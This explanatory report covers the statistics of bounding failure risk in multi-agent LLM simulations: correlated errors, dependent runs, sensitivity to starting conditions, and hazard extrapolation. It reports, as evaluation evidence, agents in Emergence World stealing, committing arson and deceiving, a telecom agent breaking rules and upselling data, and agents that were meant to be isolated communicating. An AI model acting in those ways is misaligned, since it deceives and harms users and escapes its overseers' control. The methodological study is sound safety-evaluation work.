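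The random draws were independent. When the study compared each answer with the average answer to the same question in the same run, the correlation nearly disappeared. The answers had been correlated because they shared the model's error on that question. Similarly, new seeds in a simulation can provide independent evidence about one starting condition but very little evidence about others.

An analyst who ignores the shared part becomes overconfident. Bara had a language-model agent write up to 32 reports on the same evidence and combined them as if independent. The resulting range of plausible values contained the truth 94% of the time with one report but 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become much too narrow.

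Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to all copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model observe the same teammate and infer something hidden about it, such as how it reads hints in the card game Hanabi. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time, compared with the 3.4% expected if their errors were independent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the corresponding figures were 11%, 9% and 0.15%. When one Opus copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong in about four cases out of five.

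Shared errors can make a population more or less likely to cross its limit, depending on the limit. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of overfishing during a run. If they are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one overfishes, and practically no chance that all ten do. If they only overfish together, both chances are 2%. Sharing errors therefore makes the population less likely to break a limit of zero offences, but far more likely to empty a lake that only all ten together can empty. Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this result. It means that how often a population fails can't be calculated from the failure rate of single agents alone, even if that rate is exactly right.

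Using several models reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Models from different companies still give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

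### Four attempts at each of 114 tasks

Whole runs can also depend on one another. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs in which a single agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, helped a simulated customer of a telecom company. The runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. One rule allowed the agent at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it.

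If all 456 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Huang calls this optimistic and counts tasks instead of runs, which gives 2.6%, because if a task doesn't lead the agent to break the rule on the first attempt, it probably won't on the next three. The 0.66% bound would suit a narrower claim about the average rate on those same 114 tasks, provided the attempts at each task are independent once the task is fixed. For new tasks, even the 2.6% bound depends on the 114 being a random sample of what the agent will face, which a published benchmark doesn't guarantee.

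The bound also covers only one rule, and the agent broke 13 of the other 19 at least once. The agent also never broke a rule that required it to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data, which applied in 181 runs. In one of those runs, however, it checked, found that the customer had plenty of data left, and sold more anyway.

Parallel runs may not be separate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated although they were meant to be isolated. Parallel runs can also share outside influences, as in Emergence World, where all five towns received the same weather and news.

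### The five worlds of Emergence World

Each world had the same ten roles and more than 120 tools. Each agent started with three credits and needed credits to recharge its energy. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and agents could also vote to remove one another. To earn credits, agents presented their achievements to their peers, who voted on grants. Agents also had tools for stealing credits, punching and arson, with descriptions that called these acts illegal or criminal.

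Four of the five worlds each ran on a single model. The fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The results below come from the one published run of each world.

| World | Alive at the end | Cumulative crimes over 15 days | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Almost straight rise to the end | 5 |
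| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Fast rise until all had died, within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Close to zero | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Fast rise, then level | 12 |

In a company post about the study, Akkil and colleagues say the mixed world's curve levelled off when seven of the agents died. They suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents developed some restraint, but the deaths may be a simpler explanation. If so, the flat stretch is no evidence that the survivors would stay within a limit.

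The deception classifier read all 70,489 actions in the five worlds. The team checked its flags against the records and rejected more than half of those in the mixed and Gemini worlds, some because an agent had truthfully accused another of theft or arson. It confirmed all 29 flags in the Claude world but excluded 11 that came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. The remaining 18 are the highest count of any world, but over 15 days they amount to roughly one verified deception a day, about the same rate as in the Grok world, which had 4 in about four days. The first flag in the Claude world came on the tenth day, so a nine-day run would have seemed free of both crime and deception.

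For each model, Akkil and colleagues also compared the share of agents' actions that broke the rules in the two kinds of world.

| Model | Single-model world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |

They interpret the differences as normative drift, in which agents partly adopt the norms of the population around them. On this view, less violent neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and the Claude agents picked up bad habits from theirs.

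These percentages rest on thousands of actions but very few independent events. The Claude figure is 3 violations in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three on day 10, in a single episode of retaliation against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down the shared library twice and Kade's home. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the Claude world, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. Even if actions were independent, an agent with Kade's mixed-world rate would have about a one in four chance of doing the same.

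The Gemini figure depends mainly on two agents, Flora and Mira, who committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations. The third Gemini agent committed three, so three copies of one model in the same world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Their different roles may explain some of this, but the effects of role, model and chance can't be separated with only one published mixed run. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues list 28 acts of arson by Flora in one place and 56 in another.

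### What the study supports about each model

The best-supported conclusion is that the choice of model affects the broad outcome. Repeats of each set-up ended in the same kind of outcome, although Akkil and colleagues don't say how many repeats they ran. Even two runs per set-up would be some evidence. Suppose four models were run twice each, and the eight runs produced four kinds of outcome, each occurring twice. If the model made no difference, both runs of every model would end the same way only once in 105 times, because eight runs can be paired in 105 ways. The team assigned the outcome labels by its own judgement, which weakens this argument, but a town that dies out within days is hard to confuse with one that keeps all its members.

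The study provides much less evidence about how likely any outcome is. To bound the chance of a crime in a Claude town, we would need to know how many repeats there were and whether every one had zero crimes. The repeats could be qualitatively similar even if some had a few crimes. The rates per action can't give us this bound, because they come from one run per world and nobody knows how much they vary between runs. The evidence for the effect of mixing models is the weakest, because the study tried only one mixture, with one assignment of models to roles.

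The results also don't describe each company's models in general. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because long runs with ten agents are expensive, and they say the study doesn't rank models. All the worlds also had the same ten roles, including one whose agent is told to manufacture conflict. Repeats of a set-up are therefore like the four attempts at one telecom task. They can show how reliably this town turns out the same way, but not how a town with other roles would turn out.

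*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, each time for 30 simulated days with a different seed, and calculated its confidence intervals from the differences between runs. If none of 30 such runs crossed a limit, the upper bound on the chance of crossing it within 30 days would be 9.5%. Because all 30 runs used the same parameters, the bound would apply only to a forum with those parameters.

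## How much the outcome depends on the starting conditions

A bound from 30 runs of one simulated forum applies to other forums only if the outcome hardly depends on the starting conditions. Two runs can differ because of random sampling, numerical noise in the hardware, or different starting conditions. Running the simulation again with new seeds varies the sampling and, on most servers, the noise, but not the starting conditions.

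### Sampling, numerical noise and a different start

Sampling is the random choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). Using the same seed repeats the same choices. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness, because the program then always takes the most probable token. Sampling matters more for agents than for chatbots. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that one different token can become a different search or tool call, which changes what the agent sees next.

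Runs at temperature 0 should be identical, but they often aren't. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), current models rarely give different results when the request and its batch are both the same, but batches change all the time. The answer to a request therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

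For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab made the hardware add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran slower (42 seconds instead of 26 in one speed test). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that this fix works only within one type of graphics processor, and describes another that gives identical results across types.

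Different hardware can have large effects. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit runs diverged where two tokens were almost tied. For example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that most rounding-sized changes vanish inside the model, while a few grow rapidly.

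To bound the chance of a crossing, researchers can usually treat numerical noise like the randomness from sampling. Both vary from run to run, so repeated runs cover both if the test uses the same kind of hardware and server load as the real population. Repeated runs don't cover different starting conditions unless the researcher varies them.

### What 300 seeds from one start leave open

A run from start s has probability p(s) of crossing the limit. The probability of a crossing in deployment is the average of p(s) over the starts that occur there, but runs from a single start s₀ give information only about p(s₀).

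Suppose 2% of starts always lead to a crossing and the rest never do. A researcher who picks one start at random and runs it with 300 seeds has a 98% chance of seeing no crossing. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for that start but only half the true chance across all starts. Running 300 randomly chosen starts once each would reduce the chance of seeing no crossing to 0.98^300, or about 0.2%.

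This matters more when p(s) varies more between starting conditions. If rewording a prompt never changed anything important, the results from one start could apply to many others.

### Committees that drift apart after a rewording

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested the effect of rewording on committees of five agents. Each committee discussed one of 12 policy questions, on subjects such as health, immigration and climate, for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The agents were copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, run at temperature 0 on a single processor with fixed software settings. Exact reruns produced the same tokens every time.

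They then wrote each question in 20 ways: the original, ten rephrasings by an AI and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The committees' discussions still diverged, and the final recommendation often changed. Since there was no sampling or numerical noise, only the differences in wording or formatting could have caused this.

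To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues recorded the committee's average preference after each round as three numbers, one per option, that add up to 1. Call this p_i(t) for run i after round t. With R runs, the distance between runs is the average over all pairs:

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖, summed over pairs i < j.

The growth index λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If λ is positive, the distance D(t) grows by a factor of about e^λ per round. For the reworded questions, λ was positive in nearly every case.

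Rewordings also changed some decisions when the agents judged separately. Discussion often made the decisions more sensitive to rewording, though not in every scenario. Shimao and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies existing differences.

The team also compared four committee designs on one health question, using commercially hosted models. The wording stayed the same across runs, so the index measures how fast repeated runs at temperature 0 drifted apart because of noise on the providers' side. The last two columns are calculated from the index.

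| Committee | Growth index | Growth per round | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 5.6% | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.0947 | 9.9% | 5.0 times |
| Five models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 5.3% | 2.4 times |

Roles increased the drift when all agents ran on one model but reduced it when they ran on five, so more variety does not always mean less stability. The index measures only growth in the distance between runs. A committee whose runs start far apart and stay equally far apart has an index of zero, although its decisions are hard to predict.

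Memory seems to be part of the mechanism. Each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth. Cutting this to three arguments lowered the index in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered the index in both scenarios tested. Agents that reread old arguments apparently keep reacting to early differences, which would be a concern for populations such as Emergence World that have long-term memories.

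### How often a changed token changes a decision

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where a deterministic LLM discussion can diverge. They replayed a committee's discussion exactly, disturbed the model's internal state once while it was choosing a token, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. When the two most probable tokens were close in probability, the text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%), or 13.5% excluding the 640 controls with no disturbance. When one token was clearly the most probable, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials.

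In a separate test, disturbances that pushed the model towards a tie changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for disturbances that pushed it away from one.

Few of these changes affected the outcome. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. The text remained different in all 15, but a preference or decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in only three. The 15 were not a random sample of altered discussions, and even if they had been, three out of 15 would be compatible with any true share between 4% and 48%. Some of the disturbances were also as large as the internal state itself. The experiment therefore shows that one token can change a committee's decision, but not how often this happens in practice.

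### A persona written as prose or as a list

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, again from changing only how the starting conditions were presented. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. When the team wrote this persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph, cooperation fell by 76 percentage points, with 30 seeds for each version.

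The same team's *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) puts the fall in average cooperation at 75.2 points, from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list. If the limit is that cooperation must not drop below half, these averages imply that at most one of the 30 runs with the paragraph crossed it, and at least 17 of the 30 runs with the list did. A researcher who had tried only the paragraph would have had evidence from 30 seeds that cooperation usually stays within the limit, which is false for the list.

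The same change moved cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Not every format change matters. Showing the history of the game as a table instead of a story moved cooperation by at most 14 points in any model, and only the 6-point effect for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant.

Interaction accounts for much of the GPT-5.2 result. The change from paragraph to list moved cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, but by 75 points against another copy of the model with the same persona. If one agent defects a little more readily, the other may retaliate, and then both keep defecting. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but it reduced DeepSeek's already small effect. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated how sensitive pairs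 were for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, and overestimated it for DeepSeek.

### Conversations that end in the same region

Other experiments suggest that some features of a conversation depend little on how it starts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When both agents were copies of one model, the conversations began close together and moved towards endpoints typical of that model. Claude Haiku, for example, often ended up commenting on the conversation itself. The pattern persisted when the agents had neutral roles, and in selected cases repeated with three seeds.

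Their separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how well separated each model's endpoints are from those of the nearest other model, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score compares distances between individual endpoints with the spread around one model's centre, so it is above 1 by construction. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence.

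When different models talked to each other, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. A mixed population may therefore end up closer to the usual endpoints of the models that move least.

These results are compatible with those of Shimao and colleagues. The endpoint regions are broad and mostly reflect how a model talks, so two committees can both sound like Qwen while recommending different health systems. The model may matter more than the exact starting wording for a limit on tone or flattery, but the wording can matter a great deal for a limit on decisions.

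Knowing how most runs end is also not enough to put a limit on rare events. Ko and Geiping mention Anthropic's finding that in over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. That tendency is strong, but up to one conversation in ten developed differently.

### Diverging paths inside a fixed boundary

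It is tempting to conclude that a population whose runs drift apart is in danger of getting out of hand. The classic counterexample comes from Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, who studied a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = rx − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − bz, with σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3.

The variable x describes how strongly the fluid circulates. The system contains no randomness, but nearby starting points separate at an average rate of about 0.9 per unit of time, measured like the growth index above. Two starting points a millionth apart are about 10 apart after roughly 18 units of time. Lorenz concluded that if we can't measure the present state perfectly, detailed forecasts of the distant future may be impossible.

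Yet x can't grow without limit. Knill, in *The Lorenz System*, gives a short proof that uses the quantity

V = rx² + σy² + σ(z − 2r)².

Under the equations, V changes at the rate −2σ(rx² + y² + bz² − 2brz). This rate is negative everywhere outside a bounded region, because the squared terms outweigh the last one when x, y or z is large. With Lorenz's values, V always falls when it is above about 33,450. A run that starts below this value therefore stays below it forever, which keeps x between −35 and 35. The gap between two such runs stops growing once it is about as wide as the region that contains them.

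Averages can also be stable. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even when the details do not. A researcher may therefore be able to estimate how often a chaotic population is in conflict without being able to predict whether it will be in conflict on day 40.

The committees' distance D(t) has an upper limit too. Each preference consists of three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so two runs can't be further apart than √2 (about 1.41). With 20 runs, D(t) can reach at most 0.99, which happens when the runs split as evenly as possible between complete support for each of the three options. If D(t) started at 0.01 and grew by 9.9% per round, it would reach this limit in under 50 rounds. A positive growth index therefore describes only a limited stretch of the discussion. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

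A process whose starting point stops mattering also isn't necessarily bounded. Suppose two copies of the task backlog start at 0 and 10 and receive the same random steps. The gap between them never widens, and it shrinks by one whenever the lower copy is at 0 and the step is downward, so the copies eventually coincide. The starting value then has no further effect, but the backlog still passes every limit.

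The effect of the starting conditions depends on where the limit lies relative to the paths. In the Lorenz system, no run that starts in the bounded region takes x past 35. Almost every run eventually takes x past 15, and the start affects only when this happens. Sensitivity to the start matters most when nearby starts end up on different sides of the limit, as with the two persona formats and a limit of 50% cooperation. In some populations, the starting majority determines which state the agents permanently settle into, and in some small agent economies, changing only the seed can change the final outcome.

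### Drawing starting conditions at random

The calculation for starting conditions is the same as for clean runs, except that each run needs its own independently drawn start. If 2% of starts lead to a crossing, it takes 149 starts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. It takes 29 if the share is 10% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

A run from a bad start may not always cross the limit. Suppose 2% of starts are bad and a run from one of them has a 50% chance of crossing. The table shows the chance that a researcher with 300 runs will see at least one crossing.

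| How the 300 runs are divided | Chance of seeing a crossing |
|---|---|
| 300 starts, 1 seed each | 95% |
| 150 starts, 2 seeds each | 90% |
| 30 starts, 10 seeds each | 45% |
| 1 start, 300 seeds | 2% |

Running each set of starting conditions with one seed is best for finding a crossing. Once a run has crossed, it makes sense to rerun its starting conditions with several new seeds to find out whether those conditions or chance caused the crossing.

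Drawing starting conditions independently is difficult. The 20 rewordings in Shimao and colleagues' experiment are all close variants of one text, so they are well suited to testing whether small changes matter but do not represent the range of questions a committee might face. A better procedure is to list the parts of the starting condition (wording, format, roles, memories, resources and so on), write down which versions of each part are likely to occur in use, and choose every part afresh for each run. If some parts usually occur together, such as large resources and many agents, the researcher should draw them together.

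Ye and colleagues recommend first testing the parts of the setup closest to the claim. For a claim about cooperation, that means testing the persona and game instructions before the memory format. They also distinguish changes in presentation from changes in the simulated system itself. If the outcome depends on whether a persona is written as a paragraph or a list, that dependence is an accident of implementation. If it depends on who is connected to whom in a social network, that may be a real feature of the system, and the claim should specify which networks it covers.

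### Average-case and worst-case claims

An average-case claim puts the chance of a crossing at no more than δ when the start is drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case claim requires p(s), the chance of a crossing from start s, to be at most δ for every possible start. Random sampling can support an average-case claim but is a very inefficient way to establish a worst-case one.

Emergence World's mixed town has 25,200 ways to divide its ten roles among the same mix of models, even with the prompts unchanged. If a researcher draws 149 of these assignments at random, runs each once and sees no crossing, the upper bound on the average chance of a crossing is 2%, but about 500 assignments could still lead to a crossing every time. Bounding the chance at 1% for each assignment separately would take about 300 runs of each without a crossing, or more than seven million runs in total.

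An average-case claim is enough if the starts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. If they come from a somewhat different one, and no start is more than K times as likely in use as in the test, the chance of a crossing in use is at most K times the chance in the test. With K = 10, the 2% bound becomes 20%. If a company copies one template into all its populations, the relevant number is p(s) for that template, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the company should run many seeds from the template itself.

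If an attacker can choose the start, K has no useful limit, and the average no longer matters. The researcher should then search for bad starts, for example by keeping the changes that bring the population closest to its limit and varying them further. One crossing found this way can refute the claim that no start leads to one. The share of runs that cross the limit in such a search can't be used to estimate how often crossings happen in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find them. A search that finds none may have missed the starts that lead to one.

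## Extending a result beyond the simulated horizon

Well-chosen starting conditions make a test more representative, but they don't extend the period it covers. Twenty 15-day runs without a crossing put the chance of a crossing within 15 days below 14%, but a company that wants to run the population for a year needs a figure for 365 days. To get one, a researcher has to assume something about how the risk changes after day 15.

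### Hazard, exposure and censoring

The hazard rate at step t is the chance that the population crosses its limit at that step, given that it has not crossed before:

h(t) = P(τ = t | τ ≥ t).

The cumulative hazard Λ(t) is the sum of the hazard rates up to step t. When the hazard at each step is small, the chance of staying within the limit up to step t is very nearly

P(τ > t) = e^(−Λ(t)).

A cumulative hazard of 0.15 means an 86% chance of no crossing so far, and a cumulative hazard of 3 means a 5% chance. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

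A run that stops before any crossing is censored, so we know that τ is greater than T but not by how much. Leaving out such runs would overstate the risk, and counting them as runs that never cross would understate it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles censoring in the usual way. The event is an agent's first claim, which ends its part in the run, and agents that never make one are censored at step 20. The hazard model has a separate term for each step, so it provides no estimate for step 21. The study's average waiting time also covers only the first 20 steps.

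Censoring doesn't bias the results if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk, as when the budget runs out on day 15. But if researchers switch off runs that seem to be getting out of hand, they remove the runs that were about to cross the limit. Runs in which all the agents die also need separate treatment, because dead agents can't cross a limit on misconduct.

Exposure is the total simulated time over all runs, here 20 × 15 = 300 days. If the hazard is constant at h per day, the chance that all the runs are clean is e^(−300h), however the 300 days are divided. One run of 300 days and twenty runs of 15 days then give the same 95% upper bound on the hazard, 3/300 or 1% per day. If the hazard changes with time, the two designs are very different tests, because the twenty short runs cover only the first 15 days.

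### The same clean record projected to a year

Twenty clean runs have probability e^(−20Λ(15)), which falls below 5% if Λ(15) is more than 0.150. A common choice for extending this bound is the Weibull form, Λ(t) = (t/s)^k, where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, grows in proportion to time if k = 2, and falls over time if k = ½. A year is 24.3 times as long as a run, so the bound on Λ for a year is 24.3^k times the bound for a run.

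| Assumed hazard | Growth of Λ from day 15 to day 365 | Upper bound on Λ(365) | Lower bound on the chance of no crossing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3 times | 3.64 | 2.6% |
| Grows in proportion to time | 592 times | 88.7 | Practically zero |
| Cumulative hazard grows as the square root of time | 4.93 times | 0.74 | 48% |

The record fits all three equally well, because its probability depends only on Λ(15). More clean 15-day runs would tighten the bound on Λ(15) but give no information about k. Runs with crossings would help, since they show when the crossings happened and so whether they tend to come early or late, but they cover only the first 15 days.

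Longer runs make the assumption matter less. The next table applies the same lower bound to three ways of dividing 300 days of exposure into runs, all without a crossing.

| Clean runs | Growing hazard (k = 2) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 15 days | Practically zero | 2.6% | 48% |
| 4 runs of 75 days | Practically zero | 2.6% | 19% |
| 1 run of 300 days | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

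A single run of 300 days leaves only 65 days of the year to extrapolate, so the three answers are close together. They are all very low because 300 days is too little exposure to support a claim about a year.

To show at 95% confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1%, a researcher who assumes a constant hazard needs about 298 clean run-years (solving 0.99^n = 0.05 for n), or about 7,250 runs of 15 days. The falling hazard would require about 1,470 such runs, and the growing hazard about 176,000.

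Under all three curves, a population eventually crosses its limit unless its hazard is exactly zero. The chance of never crossing is e^(−Λ(∞)), which is above zero only if the cumulative hazard Λ(∞) is finite. With k = ½, the hazard falls towards zero too slowly for that. If the hazard instead halved every 15 days, Λ(∞) would be twice Λ(15), and the same twenty runs would imply at least a 74% chance of never crossing. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed halving, which 15-day runs can't test.

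### What makes the hazard rise or fall

The hazard can rise over time because agents' errors persist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that is either clean or contaminated by an earlier error. At each step, a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated one fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. The hazard starts at zero because a clean agent has to make an error before it can fail, and it rises as the contaminated share of surviving agents grows.

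Without recovery (r = 0), 89% of runs survive 15 steps. Projecting this at a constant hazard gives a 45% chance of surviving 100 steps, but the model's true figure is 11%. With r = 0.25, the same projection gives 69% and the true figure is 64%. When agents recover quickly, the hazard soon becomes constant, so a short test predicts long-run survival much better.

Real agents seem to do worse after an error. The same paper cites a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may account for some of this gap by causing both the first failure and the later ones.

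Long-term memory could raise the hazard even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether routine memories alone make an agent less safe. An email agent's total violations rose over time, but so did those of a version without memory, because the incoming emails had changed. To avoid mistaking such changes for an effect of memory, a researcher needs to compare the agent with a memoryless version on the same stream of events. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulations, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that agents whose identity and state depend on retrieved text can also become inconsistent over long runs.

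Depleted resources reduce the margin for error. In GovSim the pool holds 100 units and collapses below 5, so agents must take more than 95 units to destroy a full pool, but only more than 35 to destroy a pool of 40. If the stock declines slowly, the hazard of collapse can therefore rise even if the agents behave the same way every round.

Learned norms work in the other direction if agents settle on quotas or punish offenders. But a curve that levels off is weak evidence of such norms, because violations in Emergence World's mixed town levelled off as most of its agents died.

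The average hazard can also appear to fall because the towns with the highest hazard tend to cross first. Suppose half of all towns have a constant hazard of 10% per day and the other half 0.1%. Among towns that have not yet crossed, the average hazard is 5% at the start, 1.9% on day 15 and 0.6% on day 30, although no town has become safer. A town drawn at random has a 35% chance of going a year without crossing. If an operator replaces the town with another random draw every 15 days, the chance of a year without a crossing is only about 5 in a million, because each replacement may be a high-hazard town.

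Such a mixture makes the constant-hazard projection too pessimistic, which is safer than making it too optimistic. The projection gives a valid lower bound whenever the average daily hazard over the year is no higher than over the first 15 days. The 2.6% bound therefore holds if the hazard is constant or falling, but a researcher who wants to rely on it has to rule out a rising hazard.

### What single agents' half-lives can show

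Researchers have debated the shape of the hazard mostly for single agents. METR measures how an agent's success rate varies with the time a human needs for the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate of failure per human-minute fitted these data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord withdrew this idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the hazard falls during a task.

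Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve can't support that conclusion, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern as the weak towns above. Zhao's example is the curve

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/m)^0.8],

where t is the length of the task and m the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Tasks with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a rising one (k = 2) can all produce exactly this curve, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. No amount of data with one run per task can tell them apart.

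Under further assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the cases k = 0.8, k = 1 and k = 2. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the probability that two runs both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t). At length m, a single run succeeds half the time in all three cases, but two runs both succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. Closer agreement between runs means more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks.

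Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the older data release, the results favoured a rising hazard. In the newer release, comparing runs from separate batches gave the same result for three of five leading models. Comparing all pairs of runs, using only tasks that people had been timed on, favoured a rising hazard for none of ten models. Longer tasks may instead be harder for agents from the first minute, which would also explain the positive results. METR's data cannot rule this out because it never includes the same task at several lengths.

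*Beyond pass@1* (2026) illustrates that problem. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* treats this as evidence that errors build up. However, in the same study, GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. Errors have had little time to build up by then, which suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start. The average over ten models also fell less steeply, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

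Populations are easier to study in one respect, because the log of a single run shows the same population at every age. Differences between starting conditions can still look like a falling hazard. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs several seeds from each starting condition and enough crossings to compare. This requires a second round of runs, because the best design for finding a first crossing uses only one seed per starting condition.

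### GovSim at ten times its usual length

Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim for both 12 and 120 rounds, which offers a rare check on a projection. The 12-round test had 50 games per scenario, and its survival score is the average share of the 12 rounds that a game lasted.

| Scenario | Share of rounds survived, 12-round test | Result of the 120-round test |
|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 99.0% | Pool at capacity until the end game |
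| Pasture | 72.0% | Half the runs over by round 12 |
| Polluted river | 84.5% | Half the runs over by round 28 |

A researcher who saw only the 12-round scores might expect the fishery to last and the pasture and the river to fail eventually, and that is what happened. The two tests together also give evidence about the shape of the hazard. If half the pasture runs end by round 12, a constant hazard must be 5.6% per round. For the river, it must be 2.4%. The next table shows the 12-round score that each shape would imply.

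| Scenario | Reported score and standard error | Constant | Growing in proportion to time | Falling (k = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 72.0% ± 4.8 | 74% | 83% | 66% |
| Polluted river | 84.5% ± 4.3 | 88% | 96% | 76% |

The constant hazard comes closest in both scenarios. This check is rough because it uses only one point from each survival curve and the agents in the two tests knew of different end dates. If the hazard stayed constant for all 120 rounds, about one pasture run in a thousand and one river run in twenty would last to the end.

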